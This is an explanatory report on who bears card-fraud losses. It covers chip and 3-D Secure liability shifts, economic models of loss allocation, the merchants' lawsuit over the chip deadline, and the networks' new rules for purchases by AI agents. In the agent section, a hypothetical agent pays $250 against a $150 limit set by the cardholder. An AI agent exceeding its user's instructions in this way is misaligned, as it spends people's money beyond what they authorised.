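| Share of fraud losses | 2011 | 2015 | 2021 | 2023 |
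|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuers | 59.8% | 58% | 33.4% | 28.3% |
| Merchants | 38.3% | 39% | 46.9% | 49.9% |
| Cardholders | under 1.8% | 3% | about 20% | 21.8% |

Issuers' share of fraud losses halved between 2011 and 2023 because losses to merchants and cardholders grew much faster than losses to issuers. For every $10,000 spent, total losses rose from $7.80 to $17.63. Issuers' losses rose from about $4.70 to about $5, merchants' from about $3 to $8.75, and cardholders' from less than 15 cents to $3.83.

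The Federal Reserve attributes most of the merchants' larger share of fraud losses to the growth of online shopping, where merchants already bore most losses, rather than to the chip rule. Merchants' share of online losses fell slightly, from 69 per cent in 2015 to 65 per cent in 2023.

The effect of the chip rule is clearer on the PIN networks, which carried very few online purchases in 2015. Merchants bore 6 per cent of all fraud losses on those networks that year. In 2023 they bore about 27 per cent of losses from counterfeit cards. By 2021, merchants on the signature networks had come to lose more than issuers to in-person debit fraud (7.9 basis points compared with 4.3).

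The rise in cardholders' losses is harder to explain, given the legal caps and the networks' zero-liability promises. Prepaid cards, which have by far the highest fraud rate, account for part of it, and cardholders bore 56 per cent of prepaid losses in 2023. But cardholders' losses on ordinary debit cards also rose, both in shops and online. Hayashi found no change between 2011 and 2021 in the regulations or network rules that protect cardholders, and suggests that issuers may have become stricter about refunds or that cardholders may have reported fraud later. Neither explanation has been confirmed, but if issuers are refusing more claims, the caps protect cardholders less than their wording implies.

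### How 3-D Secure shifts the loss online

With 3-D Secure, an online merchant can have the issuer check who is placing the order. The merchant's website sends details of the purchase through the network to the issuer, which may ask the buyer for a one-time code, a PIN or a fingerprint. This step is awkward for an AI agent, which cannot supply a fingerprint. The issuer then tells the merchant whether the buyer passed. If the buyer passed and the cardholder later reports fraud, the issuer usually cannot charge the payment back.

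A thief who has tricked the cardholder into revealing a one-time code can still pass the check and receive the $400 camera from the chargeback example. But the shop now keeps its $150 profit instead of losing $270, and the issuer loses $400. This makes some sense because the issuer chose the test and decided that the buyer had passed, while the merchant had no way to judge the answer.

Merchants use 3-D Secure widely in Australia, Britain and the European Union, but much less in the United States. An extra step at checkout can drive customers away. Suppose a shop with the same profit and losses per order receives 10,000 orders and loses $5,400 to 20 fraudulent ones. If 3-D Secure prevented all of those losses but drove away 36 honest customers, or about one in 280, the shop would be no better off.

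### Murdoch and Anderson's objection

Merchants can be led to adopt a protocol because it lets them pass on fraud losses, whether or not the protocol is any good. The security researchers Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson made this criticism of 3-D Secure in 2010, when Visa sold it as Verified by Visa and Mastercard as SecureCode. They objected that the issuer's password form often appeared inside the shop's own page, where buyers could not easily tell who was asking for the password and a fraudulent shop could imitate the form.

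*Risk and Privacy Implications of Consumer Payment Innovation in the Connected Age* (Anderson, 2012) restates the argument, calling the protocol perhaps the most successful of its kind despite its poor design. It attributes that success to the incentives for merchants, who got lower fees and protection from fraud losses. Meanwhile, banks were teaching their customers to type bank passwords into shopping sites. Anderson points to Sofort, a German payment service that asked shoppers for their bank login details and used them to pay from their accounts. German banks told customers never to share those details, but many did so willingly.

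Anderson's more serious complaint is that banks in many countries used the password as a reason to refuse refunds, arguing that a customer whose password a thief had used must have been careless. The loss then passed from the merchant to the issuer and on to the cardholder, who had no say in the design. Anderson does not measure how often this happened, and the United States may have been different. He cites a 1980 case in which Dorothy Judd disputed $800 of withdrawals and Citibank said that its systems were secure, so she must have been responsible. The judge believed Judd. In Anderson's view, Regulations E and Z made the judge's approach part of American law, while British banks wrote terms that held customers liable whenever someone used their password.

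The second version of the protocol, which the industry began to introduce in 2016, gives the issuer much more information about the purchase and the buyer's device. The issuer can approve a low-risk purchase without interrupting the buyer, and can use a banking app or a one-time code instead of a fixed password. These changes address much of the criticism of the old password form, but a thief can still talk a cardholder into approving a payment or reading out a code.

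The EU's second Payment Services Directive also changed the incentives. Since September 2019 it has required banks to apply strong customer authentication to most online payments, although regulators allowed extra time for card purchases. The buyer must provide at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). Some payments are exempt, including small and low-risk ones. If the customer's bank does not require the check, the customer bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently. A merchant or acquirer that fails to support the check must compensate the customer's bank. European law therefore shifts liability as the networks' rules did, but it also protects the cardholder, which the networks' shift did not.

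Online fraud fell in some of the countries that adopted stronger checks. Hayashi reports that the online fraud rate stayed above 20 basis points in Australia until 2019 and in France until 2020, and then dropped. In 2023 it was 19.2 basis points in Australia and 10.3 in the European Economic Area, both below the American debit rate. But the banks in these countries also used machine learning to spot suspicious payments and replaced card numbers with tokens, substitute numbers that work only for a set device or merchant. These figures therefore don't measure how much of the improvement came from identity checks.

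### What the two shifts changed

A liability shift can clearly speed up adoption of the technology it is tied to. American merchants bought chip terminals by the million, and merchants abroad took up 3-D Secure even when its design was poor. But the incentive has to be worth more to merchants than the technology costs them. A chip terminal was mostly a one-off expense, and a customer standing at the till was unlikely to leave over it. With 3-D Secure, a merchant risks losing a sale at every checkout, so many American merchants preferred to keep the fraud risk.

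A network that shifts liability for some transactions should expect some of the fraud to move to those it leaves out. American counterfeiters seem to have moved to shops without chip terminals in the first year, and British fraud grew mainly online, where the chip rule did not apply. Visa's shift excluded lost and stolen cards, and fraud with those cards tripled on the signature debit networks.

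## Whether network rules put losses in the right place

A liability rule can get merchants to buy better equipment and still put the loss on the wrong party. The networks' defenders think this seldom happens, because a network sees fraud across all its banks, deals with the same parties year after year, and earns more when people trust its cards. In *Private Disordering* (2011), the law professor Adam Levitin argues that losses instead go to whoever is least able to refuse them.

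### What a good loss rule should do

Economists would often place a loss on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could prevent it at the lowest cost. If a shop can stop a fraud for $20 and the bank would have to spend $50, making the shop bear the loss gives it a reason to spend the $20. Facciolo's *Unauthorized Payment Transactions and Who Should Bear the Losses* (2008) finds that writers on payment law repeatedly return to this idea.

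Prevention is one of three principles by which Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin judged loss rules in a 1987 article that Facciolo summarises. Loss spreading places the loss on a party that can absorb it as a routine cost, as a bank with a million customers can absorb a $2,000 theft that would badly hurt a household. Loss reduction places the loss on the party that can prevent it. Loss imposition concerns the cost of applying the rule, since an inquiry into who was careless can easily cost more than the $120 in dispute.

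Cooter and Rubin concluded that a bank should bear the whole loss if only the bank can reduce it. If the customer can reduce it too, the two should share the loss, with a fairly low limit on the customer's part, and nobody should have to prove negligence. The $50 cap on a customer's liability for credit card fraud looks much like this.

Making customers bear part of the loss when they don't read their statements does little good if they still don't read them. Facciolo repeats a story from a security blog about someone who went through their late mother's bank records and found that a pornography website had taken $75 a month for five years, or about $4,500, without either parent noticing.

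Cooter and Rubin wrote about banks and their customers. The same principles apply between an issuer and a merchant, but it is less obvious who should bear the loss. Unlike a corner shop, a national chain can spread losses about as well as a bank can, and both the issuer and the merchant can usually do something to reduce fraud.

### When both sides must take care

Suppose stolen cards cost an online shop and an issuer a combined $10,000 a month. The shop can spend $2,000 a month on software that screens its orders and stops $3,000 of the fraud. The issuer can spend $2,500 a month on better monitoring that stops a different $4,000. Both precautions save more than they cost, but each party will pay for its own only if its own losses fall by more than it spends.

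| Who bears the fraud | Shop screens? | Issuer monitors? | Remaining fraud | Spending on prevention | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop | Yes | No | $7,000 | $2,000 | $9,000 |
| The issuer | No | Yes | $6,000 | $2,500 | $8,500 |
| Half each | No | No | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| The shop if it didn't screen, otherwise the issuer | Yes | Yes | $3,000 | $4,500 | $7,500 |

If the shop bears everything, the issuer has no reason to spend $2,500 on stopping fraud that costs it nothing. If the issuer bears everything, the shop has no reason to screen. Splitting the loss evenly sounds fairer but gives the worst result here, because each party gets only half the benefit of its own precaution. The shop would be spending $2,000 to save $1,500, and the issuer $2,500 to save $2,000. (With cheaper precautions, say $1,000 and $1,500, the even split would work.)

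The last rule does better because it depends on what the shop did. A shop owes nothing if it screens its orders, so it screens them. The issuer then bears the remaining $7,000 and has reason to spend $2,500 to remove $4,000 of it. The chip rule has roughly this form, and so does Visa's rule that an issuer can't charge back a payment it approved despite a wrong security code. Such rules are also easy to apply. The payment record shows whether the terminal read a chip, so nobody has to argue about carelessness.

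But someone has to pick the right precaution. If the software cost $2,000 and stopped only $500 of fraud, the same rule would still make the shop buy it. Critics saw this danger in the early version of 3-D Secure.

In principle, the parties could make up for a bad rule themselves. A shop that bore the whole loss could offer the issuer $3,000 a month to improve its monitoring. The issuer would gain $500 after its costs, and the shop would save $1,000 after the payment. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, parties would reach deals like this whichever of them the law made liable. But thousands of issuers and millions of merchants can't negotiate one by one. A network can write a single rule for all of them, and the dispute is over whether it writes the rule they would have agreed on.

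### The case for the networks

*Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry*, a law review article that favours markets over regulation, also calls it highly unlikely that any one party is the cheapest cost avoider for card fraud. Someone therefore has to tell each party what to do, and the article doubts that any public body has the information to do this better than the industry.

Networks have unusually good information. Issuers' fraud reports let Visa compare fraud rates across merchants and acquirers, which no single bank can do. Visa also revises its rules twice a year, so it can correct mistakes quickly. On 22 July 2016, less than ten months after the chip rule took effect, Visa stopped holding merchants liable under it for chargebacks below $25, according to the law firm Vorys. Congress, by comparison, has not changed the $50 cap on credit-card holders' liability since 1970.

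Networks also have a financial reason to write good rules. Fraud makes cards more expensive to use, and a network that reduces this cost can attract more payments or charge more for them. A network has no reason to spend $2 to prevent $1 of fraud, and neither does society. The Mercatus Center, which published Cooper and Zywicki's paper, concludes from it that card systems should not aim for zero fraud.

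Gillette and Walt, in *Uniformity and Diversity in Payment Systems* (2008), prefer a range of payment methods with different rules to a single rule for all. They treat the way a buyer pays as a term of the sale. A buyer who pays by cheque can still stop the payment after inspecting the goods, which is harder with a debit card, and the price can reflect that difference if both sides understand it. They also note that the party best placed to prevent fraud may differ from one payment system to another, so a law that always put the loss on the same party would sometimes put it on the wrong one.

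Gillette and Walt's argument is mainly about the default rules that the law supplies. It supports the networks' rules only to the extent that people can choose among networks with different terms. Gillette and Walt expect risks to affect prices mainly where the parties are sophisticated or the market is busy. Many consumers don't know the rules, and may pay by debit card because it is quicker than writing a cheque.

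### A model of a network that sets its own rules

Creti and Verdier (2011), in *Fraud, Investments and Liability Regimes in Payment Platforms*, ask when a network's most profitable rule is also the best one for society. They model a monopoly network that deals directly with consumers and merchants, charges each side a fee per payment, and decides how much of the fraud loss merchants bear. They assume merchants can't charge more for card payments than for cash.

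In the model, a thief intercepts a payment with probability *x*, and an undetected fraud costs *L*. If a merchant spends *C(e)* on a level of prevention *e*, it detects the fraud with probability *q(e)*. The expected loss on each payment is therefore *x(1 − q)L*, of which the merchant bears a share *s*. When consumers bear none of the loss, the merchant increases its prevention until

*s · x · L · q′(e) = C′(e)*,

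that is, until one more dollar of prevention saves the merchant exactly one dollar of fraud. A larger share makes merchants more careful, but it also makes accepting cards less attractive, so the network has to weigh lower fraud losses against the risk of losing merchants.

If consumers bear nothing and only merchants can prevent fraud, the network makes merchants bear as much of the loss as possible. Creti and Verdier show that this is also best for society. Their formulas for a simple version of the model show why merchants need not be worse off. The figures below are invented and much larger than real card fees. They assume that the benefit of a card payment varies evenly from nothing to $1 among consumers and among merchants, that processing costs 20 cents, and that fraud would cost 20 cents a payment without prevention. A merchant that bears the whole loss finds it worthwhile to stop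 half the fraud.

| Cents per payment | Network bears fraud | Merchant bears fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer's fee | 46.7 | 45 |
| Merchant's fee | 46.7 | 30 |
| Merchant's spending on prevention | 0 | 5 |
| Merchant's expected fraud loss | 0 | 10 |
| Merchant's total cost | 46.7 | 45 |
| Network's profit | 53.3 | 55 |

Spending 5 cents on prevention saves 10 cents of fraud, and the consumer, the merchant and the network each get a third of the 5-cent gain. The merchant takes on the fraud loss but still gains because the network cuts its fee by 16.7 cents. The network cuts the fee because it would otherwise lose too many merchants.

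The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Creti and Verdier find that if the network can also invest in preventing fraud, it may make merchants bear more of the loss than is best for society, to recover what they gain from its investment. The result also fails if merchants are risk-averse, meaning they would pay extra to avoid an uncertain loss. Real card payments depart from the simple model in both ways. Issuers can do much to prevent fraud, and a small shop may well worry about a run of chargebacks that a large chain would barely notice.

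### Levitin's case against the networks

Levitin argues that network rules don't resemble the deals the parties would make if they could all bargain. The most powerful party sets the rules, and the loss often falls on the most price-inelastic party, the one least likely to leave when its costs rise. That party may be able to do little or nothing to prevent the fraud.

Suppose a network has to allocate $1 million of fraud that issuers could prevent for $200,000 and merchants couldn't prevent at all. If issuers have to bear the loss, some may move their cards to a rival network, whereas nearly all merchants would bear it and keep taking the card, because their customers carry it. The network may well put the loss on merchants, and society then loses $1 million instead of $200,000.

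Merchants also have no direct vote on the rules. An acquirer can argue on their behalf, but it has less at stake because it can pass most of its chargebacks on to them.

Levitin also points out that countries with almost identical card systems have different liability rules and security standards, and he infers that at least some of them are making a mistake. Fraud rates differed widely too, with estimates cited by Creti and Verdier ranging from 2.24 cents per $100 of card payments in Spain to 9.2 cents in the United States. Cooper and Zywicki find such variation less puzzling, because they think the best mix of precautions varies with place and time. A higher fraud rate does not by itself show that a country has the wrong rule, since lowering it might cost more than the fraud.

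In his view, the networks' restrictions on merchant pricing make the problem worse. His earlier article, *Priceless*, reports that credit-card payments cost American merchants six times as much as cash on average, and that some cards cost them twice as much as others. Yet all shoppers pay the same price, which he blames on network rules known as merchant restraints.

These restraints can also hide fraud costs. Suppose fraud adds 50 cents to the cost of a $100 order on one card and 10 cents on another. If the shop can't charge users of the riskier card 40 cents more, it has to recover the money from all its customers. They then have no reason to switch to the safer card, and the riskier network loses no business.

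*The Economic Benefits of Credit Card Merchant Restraints*, a published response, defends the restraints, arguing that without them merchants would push card use below its efficient level. Levitin expected a milder result, with merchants surcharging or refusing only the expensive cards and the networks then withdrawing those cards.

Levitin proposes that regulators coordinate card security through a body that represents everyone in the system, and that they enforce antitrust law more vigorously against the pricing restrictions. He argues at length for keeping the legal caps on cardholders' losses.

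Litigation has since given merchants part of the second remedy. In June 2026 a federal judge gave preliminary approval to a $38 billion settlement with more than 12 million merchants over card fees, according to The Daily Record's *Visa, Mastercard $38B swipe fee settlement wins judge's approval* (2026). Visa says the settlement would let merchants accept standard consumer credit cards without accepting premium or commercial ones. For five years, it would also cut the average fee that credit-card issuers keep by 10 cents per $100. A merchant that can refuse an expensive class of card has more bargaining power, though it still has no vote on who bears fraud losses.

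Levitin was more cautious about remedies in *Commentary* (2015), his conference remarks four years after his article. He conceded that private rule-makers are probably more expert and responsive than public ones, and that politics can distort public rules much as market power distorts private ones. He still favoured more antitrust enforcement but called it a poor tool for making policy. He thought better fraud data was the easiest place to start.

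Levitin also saw a drawback in protecting consumers. Shoppers who don't pay for fraud have little reason to prefer a safer payment method, so a shop may adopt a faster, less secure one to shorten its queues. Some of the resulting fraud then falls on other merchants and banks. He considered making consumers bear more of the loss when they use unsafe systems, but thought it politically impossible. Minimum security standards would address the problem more directly, but he expected messy disputes over who should set them.

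*Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry* defends the networks more broadly, citing strong competition among card companies and the voluntary choices of everyone who uses them. It argues that regulators could improve on the result in theory, but that political pressure makes this unlikely in practice. But consumers and merchants choose a whole payment service. Levitin notes that nobody buys security separately, so a network can win business with rewards or convenience even if its fraud rules are poor.

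Merchants aren't always the weaker side. Rosenberg, in *Better Than Cash*, a study of the global spread of debit and prepaid cards, warns that private rules may treat consumers unfairly because networks need to attract merchants. This fits the bargaining-power theory quite well. A network still signing up shops in a cash economy has to offer them good terms, whereas an American shop whose customers all carry Visa cards is already committed.

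The American chip deadline gives some support to each side. Defenders can cite the extra five and a half years for fuel pumps as a sensible response to an equipment shortage. But many shops said that they weren't ready either, through no fault of their own, and the networks didn't give them a similar extension.

### The merchants' suit over the chip deadline

Two Florida businesses, Milam's Market and Grove Liquors, sued Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover in March 2016. Digital Transactions' *Another Merchant Lawsuit Settlement Is Reached, This One on EMV-Related Chargebacks* reports that the two businesses counted 220 chargebacks in nine months and attributed 212 of them to the liability shift.

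The merchants called the shift price-fixing. Fraud liability is part of what a merchant pays to accept cards, and they claimed that the four networks had agreed to raise that cost together. They alleged that the networks wanted to stop merchants from steering customers towards particular cards, after a 2010 law and a 2011 settlement between the Justice Department and two of the networks had weakened the rules against steering. If only Visa had shifted fraud losses, merchants could have encouraged customers to use Mastercard instead, but steering would not have helped them avoid the losses if every network did the same.

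In September 2016, William Alsup, a federal judge in California, decided which claims could go ahead in *B & R Supermarket, Inc., et al v. Visa, Inc. et al*. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, and two of them bear directly on whether the shift put losses in the right place.

One was that merchants had paid $200 to $1,000 for a chip terminal and then waited for the networks to certify it. Until then, they bore counterfeit losses as if they had done nothing. A liability rule can't encourage a precaution the merchant has already taken, and in these cases the remaining delay came from the networks.

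The other complaint was that the networks had not reduced American merchants' fees to offset the new losses, although merchants in some other countries had received reductions. In the model, merchants who take on fraud end up better off because they pay a lower fee. If the complaint was right, American merchants took on the fraud without that reduction.

Judge Alsup dismissed the claims against the card-issuing banks and EMVCo, the company that manages the chip standard, but let the case against the four networks continue. He reasoned that in a competitive market, at least one network would have offered merchants better terms.

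The networks gave innocent explanations for acting together. According to the Kansas City Fed, they said a common schedule made the change less confusing. Robbins LLP's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval of Settlement* (2025), a brief by the merchants' lawyers, sets out the defences of the two smaller networks. American Express said it had followed Visa and Mastercard because a later date would have drawn fraud to its cards. Discover said it feared that merchants would ignore a separate timetable from the smallest network. American Express's argument is plausible, since counterfeiters look for the weakest target.

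The case moved to New York in 2017. In 2020 the court certified a class of merchants, which the lawyers estimated at about 400,000, for chargebacks from the first two years of the shift. In September 2024 the court refused to rule for the networks without a trial. It found no direct evidence of an agreement, but enough circumstantial evidence for a jury to consider. The networks had a common motive, had arguably acted against their individual interests, and had communicated extensively with one another.

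The merchants' expert estimated damages at $1.45 billion, assuming that the networks would have delayed the shift by two years if they had not colluded. According to Robbins LLP, calculations by Visa's experts ranged from $24.6 million, for a three-month delay covering only domestic debit cards, to $1.42 billion, for a two-year delay covering all cards. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how long the networks would have waited had they been competing.

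All four networks settled before trial, for a total of $231.7 million:

| Network | Settlement |
|---|---|
| Visa | $119.7 million |
| Mastercard | $79.8 million |
| American Express | $20 million |
| Discover | $12.2 million |

Robbins LLP's *Credit Card Chip Settlement* says that Judge Brian Cogan gave the settlements final approval in April 2026 and called them an "excellent outcome". They total about 16 per cent of the merchants' estimated losses, or roughly $580 per merchant before legal fees. Visa and Mastercard denied wrongdoing, according to Payment Expert's *Visa Mastercard agree $199.5m deal over chargeback rules* (2025), and the court never decided whether any of the networks had broken the law.

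The suit doesn't settle whether the networks' rules put losses in the right place. The legal issue was whether the networks had colluded, and they could choose a good or bad rule with or without colluding. But the suit does weaken Gillette and Walt's argument that merchants can choose among different terms. When every network changes the same term in the same month, merchants lose that choice, even if the networks had good reasons to coordinate. The $25 exemption is also weaker evidence that the networks govern themselves well, because it took effect four months after the merchants sued.

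The Kansas City Fed reports that Walmart and Kroger each sued Visa, and that Home Depot sued both Visa and Mastercard, alleging that the networks had prevented them from promoting chip cards with PINs. The retailers argued that this interfered with their right to choose which network handled a debit payment. If the allegation was true, merchants who bore some of the fraud losses also could not freely use the precaution they preferred.

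### What the favourable view depends on

The networks' advantages in information and speed are real, but they lead to good loss rules only under certain conditions. Ordinary card payments mostly meet six of them:

1. Everyone who can cause or suffer the loss has a contract that leads back to the network. The network can then make each party pay for the harm it does to the others. Card payments don't fully meet even this condition. Levitin points out that a data breach at one merchant can cause losses at banks that have never dealt with it. Cardholders also spend time replacing cards and updating automatic payments, and a chargeback doesn't compensate them for that.

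2. The loss is about as large as the price paid. Reversing a $400 payment for a camera that never arrived puts the buyer back where they started. If a $30 phone charger burns down the buyer's house, a chargeback returns only the $30, and the buyer needs insurance or a lawsuit for the rest.

3. The parties share a record that settles most disputes cheaply. Both banks can find out whether the terminal read a chip and whether the issuer approved the payment. Friendly fraud is an exception.

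4. Someone solvent stands behind each party. A shop with only $5,000 loses the same $5,000 whether a fraud costs $5,000 or $50,000, so the threat of the larger loss doesn't make it more careful. The threat does work on its acquirer, which has to pay the remaining $45,000.

5. The network can credibly threaten to exclude a party that breaks the rules. The threat works on merchants because few of them can afford to stop taking Visa cards. This is awkward for the networks' defenders, because the same dependence stops merchants from refusing bad terms.

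6. Losses are small, numerous and mostly independent of one another. Suppose a bank covers a million payments, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 fraud. It expects to lose $100,000 and will very rarely lose more than $110,000, so it can plan for the cost. Now suppose the only risk is a shared software flaw, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of making all the payments fraudulent at once. The expected loss is still $100,000, but the bank will almost always lose nothing and will occasionally lose $100 million, far more than it would hold in reserve for ordinary chargebacks.

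## What the card networks' rules say about purchases by AI agents

Visa added explicit rules for agent purchases in April 2026, Mastercard runs a programme for them, and American Express has promised to cover some agents' mistakes. All three built on rules written for payments that a person or a shop initiates.

### Why agents fit the old categories badly

In a cardholder-initiated payment, the cardholder takes part at the time of purchase, for instance by typing in a card number. In a merchant-initiated payment, the merchant later charges a stored card with permission the cardholder has already given, as a gym does every month. FBT Gibbons, a law firm, explains that the merchant must link each later charge to an original payment in which the cardholder took part. Visa and Mastercard each use a reference number to make this link.

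Card payments are classed as cardholder-initiated or merchant-initiated, and in spring 2026 FBT Gibbons found no network rule that created a third category. Some purchases by AI agents don't fit either one. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a certain camera if the price falls below $400, and three weeks later the agent buys it for $390 from a shop the user has never heard of. The payment isn't cardholder-initiated in the usual sense, because the user is asleep when the agent makes it. It isn't merchant-initiated either, because the shop has no earlier payment to link it to.

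Agents also tend to fail 3-D Secure checks. The issuer can use up to 150 pieces of information about the buyer's device and behaviour to decide whether a purchase is risky enough to ask for a one-time code or a fingerprint. An agent's purchase tends to look suspicious because it comes from a data centre and nobody is typing or touching a screen. When the issuer asks for a code or fingerprint, the agent can't supply one, so the purchase fails. If the shop skips the check to avoid losing the sale, it keeps the fraud risk.

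FBT Gibbons describes two existing features that can get around this. One allows a merchant or platform to start the check without the cardholder present if it can show that the cardholder gave permission in an earlier, authenticated session. The other exempts certain corporate purchases. Neither was meant for consumers' shopping agents, and issuers differ in how strictly they treat them.

A more promising method is to check the human earlier, when they give the instruction, so that the agent doesn't have to pass a test itself. Visa's European programme does this with a Payment Passkey, which ties each agent payment to a verified user and their explicit instruction. Visa says this supports compliance with the EU's rules on strong customer authentication. But the passkey shows only that the right person gave an instruction, and the agent may still have misread it.

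### Visa's requirements for agent providers

An agent provider is a company that runs an AI agent and offers it to users. Visa calls such a company an Agentic Payment Provider and sets out the requirements for it in section 4.1.23 (Agentic Platform Requirements) of the 24 October 2026 edition of its rules. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) explains the section clause by clause. Chargeflow benefits when merchants worry about disputes, but its account agrees with shorter ones from the law firm Goodwin and the web-agent company TinyFish where they cover the same points.

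If a user asks an agent to buy, for example, running shoes for less than $150 by the end of the month, the provider must obtain the cardholder's consent and check their identity before the agent can store the card or act on the request. The instruction must also have an expiry date, so that the agent can't buy the shoes next year, after the user has forgotten the request.

When the agent buys, it must stay within the criteria the cardholder set, pass the cardholder's details to the merchant, and pay with the token issued for the purpose instead of the real card number. An order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days after the payment is processed. For repeat orders, such as new shoes every six months, the provider needs the user's consent, and the orders continue until the user changes or cancels them or they expire.

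The provider must also register with Visa and keep records of each transaction, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). Visa can disqualify a provider from the programme.

The 120 days match the time an issuer has to file a fraud chargeback, but if the issuer files on the last day, the acquirer has another 30 days to respond, and by then the provider may have deleted the confirmation. Some complaints about late delivery can arrive after more than a year. A merchant that wants to rely on the confirmation should therefore save its own copy when the order comes in.

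Visa's power to disqualify a provider resembles an acquirer's power to drop a merchant. But an acquirer also risks its own money, because it pays its merchants' chargebacks when they can't. Chargeflow finds no card rule that makes an agent provider pay for a disputed purchase, and describes nobody who is liable for the provider as an acquirer is for a merchant.

Suppose a software fault makes an agent order everything twice, and 10,000 users each receive an unwanted $50 item before anyone notices. Visa could remove the provider the same day, but that would not pay for the $500,000 of unwanted goods. The ordinary dispute rules would divide that loss among merchants, issuers and cardholders. The provider would owe money only under its contracts with users and business partners, or under general law.

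### What the cardholder-responsibility clause can do

The most contentious clause, 4.1.23.10, makes the cardholder responsible for the agent provider's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction" (quoted by TinyFish). But the cardholder isn't a party to the rulebook, and an agreement between Visa and a bank can't by itself make a third party owe money, so the clause can affect cardholders only indirectly.

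The clause is most directly useful in disputes between banks. If a cardholder denies authorising the shoes, the merchant's side can answer that a registered provider placed the order, so Visa's rules treat the purchase as the cardholder's own. Chargeflow advises merchants to keep proof of the provider's registration to support this argument. It is uncertain how well the argument works, because Visa sets no separate dispute procedure for agent purchases and doesn't explain how an issuer should weigh the clause.

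If the merchant wins the chargeback dispute, the issuer may want to bill the cardholder. It would need grounds in both the law and its agreement with the cardholder. The issuer could copy Visa's clause into that agreement. TinyFish also lists an acknowledgement of cardholder responsibility among Visa's requirements, and if cardholders have to give one when they sign up, they will have accepted that responsibility directly. Even then, the law prevails over a conflicting Visa rule, so the issuer can't use the clause to avoid the statutory tests of whether a payment was authorised.

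Visa has more freedom with its own zero-liability promise, which covers only unauthorised payments. If Visa treats everything a registered agent buys as the cardholder's own purchase, the promise may not apply, which would leave the cardholder with only statutory protection.

The clause matters much less when the complaint is about the merchant. A cardholder who personally orders shoes online can dispute the charge if the shoes never arrive. The cardholder keeps that right when an agent's order is treated "as if" the cardholder had placed it.

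As reported, the clause covers any action the provider takes, even when the agent breaks its instructions. If the agent pays $250 for the shoes despite the $150 limit, the provider has violated Visa's rule on staying within the cardholder's criteria, and Visa can penalize it. But under Visa's rules, the cardholder is still responsible for the $250. Goodwin notes that following network rules doesn't protect a provider from claims that it broke its contract or exceeded its authority, so the cardholder could pursue the provider for the difference, though few people would do so over $100.

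### Mastercard's programme

Mastercard announced Agent Pay on 29 April 2025, with Microsoft and IBM among the launch partners, according to the website Suit Up Desk. Mastercard issues an agentic token, a card credential tied to one registered agent, and before the sale it records what the buyer means to buy. Merchants can recognise registered agents without rewriting their software, because the check can run on the servers that deliver their web pages. In March 2026, Mastercard and the bank Santander completed what they described as Europe's first live end-to-end agent payment within a regulated banking framework, The Paypers reports.

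Mastercard's public Transaction Processing Rules do not mention agents. FBT Gibbons pointed this out in the spring, and Chargeflow still said so in November.

A disputed Agent Pay purchase is still an online card payment, so the usual chargebacks apply. But Mastercard has not published a clause like Visa's that merchants can cite when a cardholder blames the agent. Merchants and banks have to reason from rules about stored cards, identity checks and disputes, none of which Mastercard wrote with agents in mind. This may be better for cardholders than an express rule that makes them responsible, but it makes the outcome of a dispute harder to predict.

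### American Express's promise to cardholders

American Express took the opposite approach from Visa on agents' mistakes. On 14 April 2026 it announced Agent Purchase Protection, a commitment to protect eligible cardholders from charges related to an AI agent's error. American Express set three conditions: the agent must be registered, the cardholder must have authorised it to make the purchase, and the agent must have sent American Express an authenticated record of what the cardholder wanted.

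If a user asks for size 10 shoes and the agent orders size 8, a record of the request makes the mistake easy to see. If the user asked only for "comfortable running shoes" and hates the pair that arrives, it is much harder to say that the agent made an error. American Express has not published a test for such cases. It said it will carry out the commitment "in the future", with terms and conditions to follow, and it marked agent registration as still in development.

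The risk was small when it made the promise. Luke Gebb, the executive in charge, told Fortune (2026) that there had "probably been as many press releases" about agent purchases as actual transactions.

American Express can promise more than Visa because it acts as issuer, network and acquirer on its own system. It has a contract with the cardholder, so it can offer the protection as a term of the card. It also receives the record of the user's request and deals directly with the merchant, which should make mistakes easier to investigate. Visa has no contract with the cardholder, and Chargeflow notes that Visa would need thousands of banks to agree to a similar promise.

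American Express can also weigh the cost of refunding agents' mistakes against its own fees. Suppose agents spend $1 million a month on its cards and 1 per cent of that goes on mistakes. Refunding every mistake would cost $10,000. If American Express earns 2 per cent on the purchases, it takes in $20,000 and can decide on its own that the protection is worth the cost. In Visa's system, the issuer earns this kind of fee and pays the refund, so if Visa promised to cover agents' mistakes, its member banks would have to pay.

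That obstacle is not absolute. Visa already makes issuers honour its zero-liability promise, and it could require them to cover agents' errors too. An individual issuer could also offer this protection to its own customers if it could reliably find out what they had asked their agents to buy.

American Express expects merchants to have fewer disputes because it can see more of each transaction, but the announcement doesn't say who pays when one occurs. For the size 8 shoes, American Express could refund the cardholder and absorb the cost, or take the money back from the shop. If the shop has to pay even though it sent exactly what the agent ordered, the protection increases cardholders' confidence in agents but reduces merchants' confidence in them.

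### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa on 13 November 2026. American ChatGPT Pro subscribers can use it through dots, OpenAI's always-on agents. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as the first wallet that both hides card details from agents and requires a security check for every purchase.

Park's *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (2026), a Korean guide to ChatGPT Wallet and its terms, explains how a purchase works. The agent picks a product and takes it to the merchant's checkout. The user then sees the merchant, the items, the total, the card, the delivery details and any terms for repeat payments, and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network creates a token only after this approval, and the agent enters the token on the merchant's ordinary payment page.

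In OpenAI's demonstration, a user with a budget of about $100 asks the agent to find a gift, and it proposes a set of herbs at $59.97 before tax. The user approves a total of $66.30. Under the Wallet's terms, the approval covers only what the screen showed. If the shop raised the total to $80 before payment, the agent would have to ask again.

This design avoids much of the classification problem, because a person approves each purchase shortly before it goes through. It also makes a wrong purchase less likely, but a user may still approve a plane ticket without learning that it is non-refundable, because the return policy isn't among the details that Park lists on the approval screen.

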